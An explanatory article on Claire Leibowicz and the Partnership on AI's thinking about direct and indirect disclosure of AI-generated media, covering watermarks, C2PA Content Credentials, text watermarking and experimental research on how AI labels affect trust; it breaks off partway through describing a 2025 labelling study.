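# Claire Leibowicz on direct and indirect disclosure of AI-generated media, C2PA and AI labels

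## What are direct and indirect disclosure, and why separate them?

Direct and indirect disclosure are two ways to signal that a picture, video or recording is synthetic media, meaning that someone generated or significantly altered it, usually with AI. A direct disclosure is one that viewers or listeners can perceive, such as a label under a video or a spoken notice before an audio clip. An indirect disclosure is hidden from them in the file itself or in a database, and software or a specialist has to read it. Both terms appear throughout the guidance of the Partnership on AI (PAI), an American nonprofit, and the writing of Claire Leibowicz, who has led its work on AI and media.

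Leibowicz has been at PAI since it started and led the development of its guidelines on synthetic media, according to ISOJ's *Claire Leibowicz*, a biography from a 2025 journalism conference. The biography gives her title as head of the AI and Media Integrity Program. By March 2026 she was director of AI, Trust, and Society, her title in Leibowicz and Saltz's *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (2026) and, that May, in Saltz and Leibowicz's *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). She is also a doctoral candidate at Oxford, where she studies AI governance and synthetic media.

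A coalition from technology companies, civil society and universities founded PAI. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially supported it with multi-year grants, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. Corporations and foundations now fund it, and an older PAI funding page names the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Sloan foundations, among others. Companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, PAI treats its main corporate funding as unrestricted general support, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. These are sensible safeguards, though the description comes from PAI itself. Three of the initial funders, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also run tools and platforms that the guidance covers.

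### The Framework of February 2023

PAI published that guidance on 27 February 2023 as Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), also called the Synthetic Media Framework. A public draft had appeared the previous summer as *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). More than 50 organisations worked on the text over about a year, but PAI explains on the Framework's website, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, that it was the main arbiter of the wording. The definitions are best read as PAI's, not as language every participant agreed to. The Framework is voluntary. PAI does not audit or certify anyone, and compares the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws.

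Eighteen organisations support it. PAI required a case study from each, and the published cases show how mixed the group is:

- AI developers and toolmakers: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Adobe, Synthesia, D-ID, Respeecher and Truepic
- platforms: Meta, TikTok and Bumble
- broadcasters: the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada
- civil society and research groups: WITNESS, Code for Africa, Meedan, Thorn and researchers at Stanford HAI

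The Framework divides responsibility among builders, creators and distributors. Builders, including AI companies, open-source developers, academic researchers and app stores, make the tools. Creators, whether production companies or hobbyists, make the media. Distributors spread it. PAI distinguishes between news organisations, which choose what they run, and platforms, which mostly host what other people upload. One company can belong to several groups. For example, a social media platform with its own image generator is both a builder and a distributor.

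PAI asks builders to provide disclosure tools and to work indirect signals into their code, datasets and models as best they can. It asks creators to disclose synthetic elements, especially when knowing about them would change how people interpret the content. It asks distributors to disclose synthetic material made by others when they confidently detect it.

PAI repeats the same two definitions for all of them. Direct disclosure is "viewer or listener-facing" and includes content labels, context notes, watermarking and disclaimers. Indirect disclosure is "embedded" and includes cryptographic provenance, such as the C2PA standard (an open format for signed records of a file's history), traceable elements in training data and outputs, file metadata, the composition of pixels, and a disclosure statement in a single frame of a video. Although that statement consists of words on a screen, PAI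 presumably counts it as indirect because a single frame lasts perhaps a thirtieth of a second and hardly anyone watching would notice it.

Those definitions mention watermarking only under direct disclosure. But elsewhere in the Framework, PAI asks builders for durable signals "such as watermarks or cryptographically bound provenance" and wants them to be "discoverable". A visible logo wouldn't need to be discoverable, so PAI was already using "watermark" in two senses.

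### What "watermark" meant in 2023

Leibowicz took up the problem in *Why watermarking AI-generated content won’t guarantee trust online*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2023. In late May, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon had spread online and caused a dip in financial markets. In July, seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, "such as watermarking". The term had suddenly become common, and she thought the people using it were misunderstanding one another.

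Some people used "watermarking" to mean a visible mark, like the "Getty Images" text across a stock photograph. Others meant a technical signal inside the content that people cannot see or hear. The popular press also used the word for cryptographically signed provenance, which the White House commitments described too and which requires no invisible signal in the picture. It also served as a catch-all for disclosure of any kind. Leibowicz grants that arguments over definitions can look pedantic, but she argues that companies cannot agree on standards for a technique if they have different techniques in mind. She gives the White House material as an example. Its summary suggested watermarks for every type of AI output, while the full text's commitment covered only audio and visual material. She suspects text was left out because invisible marks are much easier to tamper with there.

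She then proposes six questions for judging any disclosure method, and these are hers alone:

1. Can someone tamper with it?
2. Is it equally durable in different types of content?
3. Who can detect it?
4. Does it preserve privacy?
5. Do visible disclosures help audiences understand what AI did?
6. Could visible marks on AI content reduce trust in real content?

The questions are arguably a better reason to separate the two kinds of disclosure than her definitions are. An engineer with access to the system can test whether a signal survives tampering or reveals the photographer's identity. But it takes research on people to learn whether audiences will understand a mark, or start to doubt everything that lacks one. Viewers might learn nothing from a very robust watermark, and a clearly worded label misleads them if the signal behind it is wrong.

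Another reason to keep the terms apart, which she does not spell out in the essay, is that if "disclosure" covers both, a company can truthfully say that it discloses its use of AI even if viewers never see any notice of it.

### PAI's glossary

Partnership on AI (PAI) made a fuller attempt to settle the vocabulary in *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*, whose first part covers indirect disclosure. The glossary appeared between 30 October 2023 and 6 June 2024. In it, PAI calls a White House executive order "recent", and WITNESS (2024), a human rights group that works on video and technology, dates that order to 30 October. The later limit comes from *PAI’s comments on NIST AI 100-4, Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which links to the glossary. Seven workshops with the 18 organisations collaborating on the Framework informed the text, though PAI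 notes that it need not reflect the view of any of them.

The umbrella term is "synthetic media transparency methods". Under it come direct disclosure, indirect disclosure and synthetic media detection. These are the techniques, with PAI's examples:

| Method | What happens | What it takes to read it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Someone changes the content perceptibly | Eyes or ears | Meta AI's Imagine |
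| Invisible watermark | Someone changes the content imperceptibly | The right watermark detector | Google's SynthID |
| Fingerprint: cryptographic hash | Someone stores a code that matches only exact copies | The database of codes | YouTube's Content ID (for fingerprinting in general) |
| Fingerprint: perceptual hash | Someone stores a code that still matches after minor changes | The database of codes | As above |
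| Signed metadata | Someone attaches information with a cryptographic signature | Software that checks the signature | C2PA |
| Unsigned metadata | Someone attaches information without a signature | Software that displays metadata | IPTC |
| Synthetic media detection | Nobody adds anything; software looks for telltale patterns | A detection model | Intel's FakeCatcher |

Every row except the last is what PAI calls a proactive method, meaning that somebody applies a signal on purpose. The model may apply the signal automatically during generation, or someone may add it afterwards. Detection is a derived method, because it works from whatever the content happens to contain. The difference matters most when somebody wants to deceive, because, as PAI acknowledges, bad actors will not apply proactive signals to their own work and may try to alter the ones they find.

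Software can add an invisible watermark to a picture by slightly adjusting the colour of small clusters of pixels so that the adjustments together form a sort of barcode, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*. Fingerprinting leaves the pixels unchanged. Software computes and stores a hash, a code derived from the content, then checks later copies by computing their hashes and looking for a match. If the hash is cryptographic, changing one pixel breaks the match. A perceptual hash can still match after small changes, but the match is only probable.

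Fingerprints also show that PAI's definition of indirect disclosure had changed. The Framework described indirect disclosure as "embedded", but as PAI points out, a hash in a database is not embedded in the file. The glossary's test is instead whether the signal is user-facing. This is a better test because policymakers can use it to determine whether the public will see anything.

Metadata is information attached to a file. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, has looked at how metadata could distinguish an unmodified photograph from a collage or from something made purely by an algorithm. Someone can rewrite unsigned metadata without leaving a trace, but a signature makes later changes detectable. PAI's definition uses the term "secure encryption" for this, which is imprecise because signing information does not hide it.

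The remaining entries concern access to detection tools. If anyone can run a watermark detector or a detection model, a forger can use it to test fakes until one passes. If only a few companies can, everyone else has to trust their results. PAI favours a middle level of access. Leibowicz had raised the same dilemma in her MIT Technology Review essay, where she worried about large AI companies becoming gatekeepers.

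PAI published the glossary with evaluation questions and initial guidance on combining the methods, and listing a method there does not mean PAI endorses it. PAI's preferred combination is clear from its 2026 advice to European officials, *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, which supports three layers (watermarking, fingerprinting and cryptographic metadata) and traces the idea to the Framework and the glossary.

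### From the generator to the label

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a realistic photograph of a flooded street. The generator adjusts some pixels to form an invisible watermark as it produces the picture. The company behind the generator stores a perceptual hash of the image in its database and attaches signed metadata recording that an AI tool made it. The user can't see any of this by looking at the picture.

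That person crops it and posts it on a social media platform. The platform's software looks for the metadata, which cropping or uploading may have removed. It can also run a watermark detector if the builder has shared one, and compare hashes if it has access to the builder's database. If any of these checks succeeds, the platform has good reason to think that AI made the picture. So far, though, the builder has disclosed this only to the platform, through the file, and the audience hasn't been told.

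The platform now has to decide whether to tell its users, and in what words. Direct disclosure happens only when "AI-generated" appears next to the flooded street. Partnership on AI (2024) urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to describe the whole sequence as "Direct Disclosure informed by Indirect Disclosure", arguing that people will ultimately encounter only the direct part. NIST's draft report already used the two terms, but inconsistently. The Mozilla Foundation's *In Transparency We Trust* divides the field in a similar way, with a class of "human-facing methods".

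Either step can happen without the other. A platform may find a signal and show nothing, perhaps because AI only adjusted the lighting. Or the person who posted the flooded street may write "made with AI" in the caption, which is a direct disclosure with no hidden signal behind it. PAI allows for both cases in its glossary, where it writes that direct disclosures are "often" informed by indirect ones and that indirect signals guide what audiences see "when appropriate".

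### Where the categories strain

Partnership on AI's glossary is inconsistent about visible watermarks. It gives watermarks as an example of indirect disclosure, which by definition is not user-facing, but then defines a visible watermark as one that people can perceive without a detector. Leibowicz's August 2023 essay is clearer, classifying visible watermarks as direct disclosure and invisible ones as indirect. Partnership on AI also lists visible watermarks among direct signals in its comments to NIST, so the glossary entry looks more like a mistake than a change of position. The mistake is easy to make because "watermark" names a technique, while "direct" and "indirect" depend on who perceives the result.

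Detection is harder to classify because disclosure means choosing to reveal something, while a detection model infers its answer from patterns that nobody meant to leave. PAI sets detection apart in the glossary for this reason. In 2026 it still treated detection separately, warning that detectors are never completely accurate and go out of date quickly. Detection is still a form of transparency in the wider sense, since a platform can label a picture based on a detector's result. But the boundary between detection and disclosure is not entirely firm. In the Framework, PAI asks builders to develop technologies that are as "forensically detectable as possible", and traces left on purpose so that detectors will work are close to a watermark.

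The word "disclosure" is open to question in "indirect disclosure", because audiences never see the signals. Partnership on AI (PAI) concedes in its glossary that indirect disclosure will not always produce transparency for audiences. It keeps the term because the signals do inform the organisations that make and spread content, and because the name is a reminder of what the signals are for.

Several PAI partners prefer to call all the indirect methods "provenance". In policy debates the word often means metadata alone, and in 2023 Leibowicz used it for cryptographically signed metadata. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* describes provenance and watermarking together as ways to encode media with metadata, although PAI lists watermarks and metadata separately. The word is probably most useful for the information itself, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it has changed.

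## What can C2PA and other hidden signals establish, in her view?

Leibowicz wants more companies to use C2PA, the open standard for signed provenance records. She thinks it gives platforms useful technical facts about a file, but that platforms still have to decide which facts to tell users and how.

### How C2PA works

The coalition behind the standard launched in 2021, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by a nonprofit research group. The record that C2PA attaches to a file is a manifest, better known to the public as a Content Credential. C2PA (2025) describes three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature. For the AI-made picture of a flooded street, the process would run roughly like this:

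1. The image generator writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Two kinds are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited".
2. The other compulsory assertion holds a cryptographic hash of the picture, which ties the manifest to that exact file.
3. The generator gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. A certificate from an approved authority links that key to the company or product. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to check that a website is genuine.
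4. If someone edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software writes a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". The prompt that somebody gave an AI tool can be an ingredient too.
5. A platform, or a viewer with the right tool, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a trust list. The software then computes the picture's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

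Anyone with suitable software can still read the manifest. If the checks succeed, the platform knows who signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it or the picture since, but not whether the picture is truthful. C2PA explicitly declines to judge that, and *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A photographer can stage a scene and sign the result. Somebody can also post a correctly signed photograph of an old flood and claim it happened this morning, although the date in the manifest might show that the claim is false.

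The assertions may be false, and the risk depends partly on where they are signed. Young and colleagues trust signing in a well-run data centre far more than signing on a personal computer, whose owner can usually modify any program on it. They describe an attacker who makes an AI image, strips its manifest and watermark, takes a screen capture, and signs the capture with a stolen certificate, asserting that a camera took the picture. The checks will catch this if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Certificates can now record how secure the signing environment was, but Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how to show this to the public.

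### What survives a screenshot

The generator added signed metadata and an invisible watermark to the flooded-street picture, and the company stored a perceptual hash of it in its database. Suppose the company also stored a cryptographic hash, and someone takes a screenshot of the picture and sends it through an app that compresses it again.

A screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the original's signed metadata and its cryptographic hash doesn't match. The watermark may survive if the compression isn't too severe, and the perceptual hash will probably still match.

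The main argument for combining methods is that a platform can recover a picture's history even when a screenshot of it arrives without the manifest. A watermark can hold an ID number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. If the watermark is gone too, a perceptual hash may still lead to that copy.

But recovering the manifest doesn't restore the certainty that came with it. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from checking the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was an exact copy of what the signer had signed, and a fingerprint match alone was never enough. In 16 of the 20, the attached manifest passed its checks, and in the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

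The screenshot isn't one of the 20. It can't match the hash of the original picture in the recovered manifest, so the result is "media modified" with low confidence, or with the lowest confidence if only the fingerprint still works. This caution is justified because someone could change a small but important detail without changing the fingerprint.

Young and colleagues suggest considering public checking tools that show only high-confidence results. A platform that followed this strictly would tell its users nothing about the screenshot, even after finding the watermark. That seems excessive if users only want to know whether AI made the picture. Young and colleagues accept in the same report that a good watermark can reliably convey a simple fact such as "AI-generated".

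### Her four questions about hidden signals

Four of the six questions that Leibowicz posed in MIT Technology Review in 2023 concern hidden signals, and the first is whether people can tamper with them. She thought that removing or altering a watermark was difficult but possible. Young and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image or sound, and they expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Removing C2PA metadata takes no skill. Forgery is harder but arguably worse, because a forged watermark can make a real photograph look AI-made. Leibowicz also warned that bad actors could switch to open-source tools that add no watermark. Hidden signals therefore work best on content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone or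 who lack the skill to do it well.

Her second question is whether a signal is equally durable in different media, and her main example of a medium where it is less durable was text. Companies now watermark text anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method Anthropic chose for Claude, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally a random number determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved.

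The estimate gets better as the passage gets longer. Short passages, factual statements and computer code hold little or no watermark because they leave the model few free choices. Rewriting every word removes the watermark, and Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermarking method. Even a clear result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could end up with an AI signature on releases that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up or translated. This is right about translation, where Claude chooses every word, but Anthropic says light proofreading probably leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. Leibowicz's doubts about text therefore still seem justified, even though new EU rules have pushed companies into marking it.

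The third question, who can detect the signals, returns to the dilemma over access. Young and colleagues describe one danger of open access, the "oracle attack", in which an attacker uses a detector's answers to work out how the watermark functions. They want safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before companies open their detectors to the public. Anthropic has kept its text detector in private preview, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses can apply. Since access is for organisations, a university could test a student's essay but the student could not check the result, which is the kind of gatekeeping Leibowicz worried about.

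C2PA largely avoids the problem because anyone can read a manifest, and Anthropic offers a free tool for checking its own. The gatekeeping applies to signing instead. Companies that want C2PA to list their products as conforming must sign a legal agreement with it and provide evidence that they meet its requirements.

Finally, she asks whether hidden signals protect creators' privacy. She gives the example of a human rights defender whose watermarked photographs of abuses reveal their identity to an authoritarian government. Just knowing that this could happen might deter people from taking pictures. The World Privacy Forum's review supports the concern. C2PA metadata can include the creator's identity and precise location. The standard is meant to be opt-in for creators and allows some sensitive details to be redacted, but companies that build C2PA into their products could override these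 protections, and some kinds of assertion can't be redacted at all. C2PA warns in its own analysis of possible harms that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible and that governments might misuse the system.

The danger of identifying the user is probably greater with cameras than with AI tools. Anthropic states that neither its text watermark nor its file credentials identify the user. A phone, by contrast, can determine its owner's location, and Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones support C2PA. People can decline to use credentials, but the World Privacy Forum points out that missing metadata can reduce trust in a file. Fewer people may then believe footage from a witness who turned credentials off for safety. Better engineering can only partly solve this, because the details that make a record convincing are often the ones that identify the person who made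 it.

### Her view of C2PA

Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, called Meta's adoption of C2PA "commendable" because it lets platforms act on "impartial technical signals" in the files they receive. She considers it equally vital to standardise how these signals travel across the web and how platforms convey them to audiences. In a late 2024 interview, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, she argued that even perfect technical signals would still have to be explained to people. She also credited PAI with helping to "catalyze adoption" of C2PA.

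PAI and C2PA have many of the same backers. When Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, the other members included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Truepic, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*. All seven also support PAI's Framework. "Impartial" is therefore a generous description of the standard, though the overlap doesn't make her wrong about it. The check is impartial in that the software applies the same rules to every signer, but each signer chooses what to record in the assertions.

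An attack that Young and colleagues describe strongly supports her larger point that good signals don't settle what to tell people. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and the tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform tells users only that the picture is AI-generated or modified, they may dismiss a real photograph as fake. If it shows them the original and marks the edited area, they can see that the change doesn't matter. A stronger signature or watermark wouldn't help, since the signals were already accurate.

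Because the full record can overwhelm people, C2PA recommends four levels of detail. The first shows only that credentials are present and whether they are valid, and the second adds a short summary. Platforms still have to choose what goes in the summary. Speaking to Kahn (2024) for *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems*, Leibowicz compared the problem to nutrition labels on food and said there was room for debate about what ordinary users should see. She thought wider adoption of C2PA, more agreement within the industry and eventually some government action would all help.

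### What LinkedIn found

Kahn was writing about a case study of LinkedIn that Partnership on AI (2024) had just published, based on the company's answers. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and co-founded C2PA, so LinkedIn had little reason to exaggerate the standard's problems.

LinkedIn puts a small "CR" icon on any image or video that comes with Content Credentials. Clicking it shows which camera or AI tool made the content, whether AI generated all or part of it, and who signed the credentials and when. Few files had credentials, so the icon rarely appeared, and many users who saw it weren't sure what it meant. Microsoft's research had also found that people understood "certified", "verified" and "signed by" quite differently, so the wording of the details mattered.

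The company also raised two security problems. A creator can enter false metadata and then apply a valid signature. Someone can also take a screenshot of the credentials as LinkedIn displays them, edit the text and post the altered image elsewhere. Cryptography protects against the altered screenshot only if viewers know to check the actual file.

Kahn found further reasons for the low adoption at Synthesia, an AI avatar company that supports PAI's Framework but did not add C2PA to its videos by default. Its spokesperson, Alexandru Voica, said that the metadata could make files much larger, that few customers had asked for it, and that video encoders on many social media platforms stripped it out anyway. Voica still expected a future in which, if something has no credentials, "by default you shouldn't trust it". Leibowicz was more sympathetic to creators who did not add credentials. An earlier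 PAI case study had found that users often avoided content with Meta's AI label, even when little AI had been used on it.

### Adoption since then

More tools now add credentials than when LinkedIn answered PAI's questions. Besides the Pixel 10, Young and colleagues list recent cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon. OpenAI and Google's Gemini record in a C2PA manifest that AI made an image, but they use different versions of the standard, so platforms don't read them consistently, according to IPTC. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but Meta AI puts the same information in ordinary IPTC metadata, which is weaker because it has no signature. IPTC recommends using both methods.

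Anthropic committed to marking the output of Claude models launched from 2 August 2026, and has since extended this to many older ones. It watermarks text and adds C2PA metadata to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images. Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot or re-saving a file can strip the metadata, and that a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the content. Google already watermarks Gemini's text and OpenAI is testing the same for ChatGPT, according to CEPA, a policy research organisation.

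Progress is less even among platforms. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and YouTube has supported credentials since 2024. But Young and colleagues report that some social media sites still remove metadata when people upload files. They also show how five platforms handled the same AI-made image with Content Credentials in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed its icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to disclose that the image was AI-made.

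Platforms may soon strip provenance data less often. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to look for provenance data that meets widely adopted standards, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues warn that "widely adopted standards" could include unsigned metadata that someone has already manipulated, which platforms would then show to the public.

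## What do AI labels imply about labelled and unlabelled content?

An AI label describes how a picture, video or recording was made. Viewers may also read it as a judgment about whether the content is true, and they may draw conclusions about unlabelled content. The last two of Leibowicz's six questions from 2023 are about these inferences, and she considers the one about trust in real content perhaps the thorniest.

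### How people read a label

Leibowicz studied visible labels before AI labels became common. In *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms*, Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020) looked at how Americans reacted to labels on misleading pictures and videos, mostly labels from fact-checkers. They recruited people who used at least one news source with a poor record for accuracy. Emily Saltz was Leibowicz's colleague at PAI, and Claire Wardle worked at First Draft, an organisation that studied misinformation.

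In the first study, 15 people each gave an hour-long interview and looked at a doctored photograph of a shark on a highway, with labels in the style of Reddit, Instagram and Twitter. In the second, 23 other people kept a diary for 11 days and took screenshots of images and videos that provoked a strong reaction or had a platform's label. Only 14 of the 121 entries included a label.

Of the interviewees, eight thought platforms had a duty to mark false content, and seven found labels judgmental or paternalistic. One woman had shared a false picture to teach others to check facts, but Facebook flagged it. She said she deleted the post because the label "makes you look like an idiot".

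The samples are far too small to show how common these reactions are, and eight of the 15 interviewees were Republicans. A fact-check is also more provocative than an AI label because it tells people they are wrong. One participant preferred Twitter's label because it seemed to come from a machine rather than human checkers, which is mildly encouraging for labels based on technical signals.

But technical wording can confuse people too. Leibowicz recalled in MIT Technology Review that a participant in her 2021 research had misread Twitter's "manipulated media" label. He thought it meant that "the media", as an institution, was manipulating him, when Twitter meant that someone had edited the video to mislead viewers.

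Companies that applied PAI's Framework later reported a similar problem with AI labels. PAI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* (2024), which sums up their experience, warns that many people read a label meant as a neutral technical description as a sign that the content is "true" or "false". One organisation also told PAI that most AI-edited content on a social media platform had only cosmetic or artistic edits. PAI doesn't name the organisation or give an exact figure, so this is weak evidence about platforms in general. If both observations are right, a platform that labels every AI edit will mostly cast doubt on content whose meaning AI didn't change.

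### "Made with AI"

Meta's "Made with AI" label relied partly on signals in files, such as C2PA metadata. Users complained that Meta had falsely flagged their images, and the company hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info", as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues recount in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

The signals may have been correct. One platform told PAI that many creators didn't know they had done any AI editing that would trigger a label. If a tool had correctly recorded a trivial edit, the label's only mistake was the word "made". "AI Info" avoids that mistake because it is vague, but viewers can't tell from it whether AI generated the scene or cleaned up the sky.

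In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz had already warned in 2021 of an "attribution fallacy", in which naming AI as the author exaggerates what the technology did and hides the people who edited the result. There is now good evidence for this with text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) reported two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and reduced people's willingness to share them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work, but they didn't equate "AI-generated" with "false". So PAI's summary is slightly too simple, at least for headlines, because people can understand that a label doesn't mean the content is false and still rate it as less accurate.

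### What a missing label suggests

Shane and colleagues also asked whether labelling only some AI media would create an "implied un-manipulated effect", in which people wrongly assume that the rest is unmanipulated. Later researchers call this implied authenticity. Shane and colleagues modelled the question on the "implied truth effect", which psychologists had found with fact-checks.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports the original experiment, in which 5,271 Americans saw 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the 12 false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the rating of false headlines without a tag rose to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to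 0.542.

These effects are small, perhaps because the tag was easy to miss. In a second experiment, the warning was a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, and 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing various headlines. The control group would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. In the group that saw the stamps, the figure was 16.1% for stamped headlines and 36.2% for unstamped false ones. Afterwards, 38.3% of this group said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

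This inference is reasonable if people believe someone checks most of what they see, and many do. Saltz, Barari, Leibowicz and Wardle surveyed 1,207 Americans in March 2021 for *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood*. About 40% thought platforms checked most or all content, and another 17.5% weren't sure. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase the overall belief in and spread of fake news if they appeared on fewer than a third of false headlines. They add that the effect may be weaker where people know most headlines go unchecked.

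Someone who sees no AI label on a picture may conclude that it is real, and then that what it seems to show is true. The first conclusion can be sensible and the second wrong. In an invented example, a platform hosts 1,000 images, of which 300 are AI-made, and it labels 200 of those. Of the 800 unlabelled images, 700 are not AI-made, so a viewer can sensibly assume that an unlabelled image is real. But if 20 of the 1,000 images are deceptive and 18 of these have no label, the missing label is no evidence that what an image seems to show is true.

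| | All images | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| AI-made | 300 (30%) | 200 (100%) | 100 (12.5%) |
| Deceptive | 20 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 18 (2.25%) |

An unlabelled image is less likely to involve AI, but it is slightly more likely to be deceptive than the average image on the platform, and more than twice as likely to be deceptive as a labelled one.

This happens whenever labels cover a smaller share of deceptive images (here 10%) than of all images (here 20%). That seems plausible, because deceivers have a reason to strip out signals and some use real photographs with false captions, which an accurate AI label wouldn't mark. If platforms became unusually good at catching deceptive AI images, a missing label would be mildly reassuring on both counts.

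### Too little trust

Leibowicz's 2023 essay raises the opposite worry. She reports that many people on policy teams feared that a premature push to label all generated content would bring about the liar's dividend. The term usually refers to the benefit that liars gain from general doubt, as when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. She uses it more broadly for the doubt itself, when people so often suspect content of being AI-generated that they stop trusting real content. This worry is partly why she was unsure whether minor uses of AI, such as the iPhone's portrait mode, warrant disclosure.

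AI labels could lead people to trust unlabelled content too much, by implying that it is authentic, or too little, by making them doubt media in general. Both could happen in the same person, who might accept an unlabelled holiday photograph without thinking but dismiss an unlabelled recording that embarrasses their favourite politician. It would take empirical research to find out which effect is stronger overall, and the answer may change as people get used to labels.

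Marking authentic content is another option. YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose C2PA metadata supports it, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest exploring more ways to certify authentic content. But once enough real content is marked, unmarked content starts to look suspicious. Voica, Synthesia's spokesperson, expected distrust to become the default.

In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, a third group saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines and "FALSE" stamps on three quarters of the false ones. The implied truth effect slightly reversed: people would have shared 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% in the control group. But their willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, from 40.9% to 35.2%. Content Credentials might do less harm to unlabelled true content, since they don't certify that content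 is true, but viewers may not notice the difference.

A missing credential is stronger evidence of deception when a larger share of honest creators use credentials. Suppose none of the 20 deceptive images in the same 1,000 has credentials. If 5% of the 980 honest images have them, then 2.1% of the images without credentials are deceptive, barely more than the 2% overall. If 90% have them, the figure is about 17%. Even then, 98 of the 118 images without credentials are honest, and people following Voica's rule would distrust all of them.

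### Experiments with AI labels

There is good evidence that labels help with misleading AI images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested them in two experiments with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed the post's claim. Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

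The wording of a label affected how much it reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people had the largest effect, a reduction of 0.34. The plain AI label had little or no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, although participants found it useful for understanding how the image was made. This fits Leibowicz's point that people care about whether a claim is true, and that the method of production is only a proxy for that.

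The benefits of labelling text are less clear. Most label experiments use volunteers from online panels, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which is better for generalising to the whole population. An AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues surveyed 1,601 Americans using messages about policies in four areas, including geoengineering and drug importation, and found that labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. People may therefore trust a labelled text less without being any harder to persuade. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI also made correct science posts less credible.

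None of this tests implied authenticity. Wittenberg and colleagues discuss it as a possible side effect, but each of their participants saw only one post, so none could compare labelled and unlabelled posts. Altay and Gilardi did include a group in which only half of the AI-generated headlines had labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover onto the unlabelled headlines.

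Höltervennhoff and colleagues did find one with pictures. In April 2025, they showed 24 news-style posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. Half the posts had human-made images and half had AI-generated ones, and each set was split evenly between true and false claims. The control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI-generated image. In a third group, a third of the images were mislabelled, so that AI-generated ones lacked the label or human-made ones had it.

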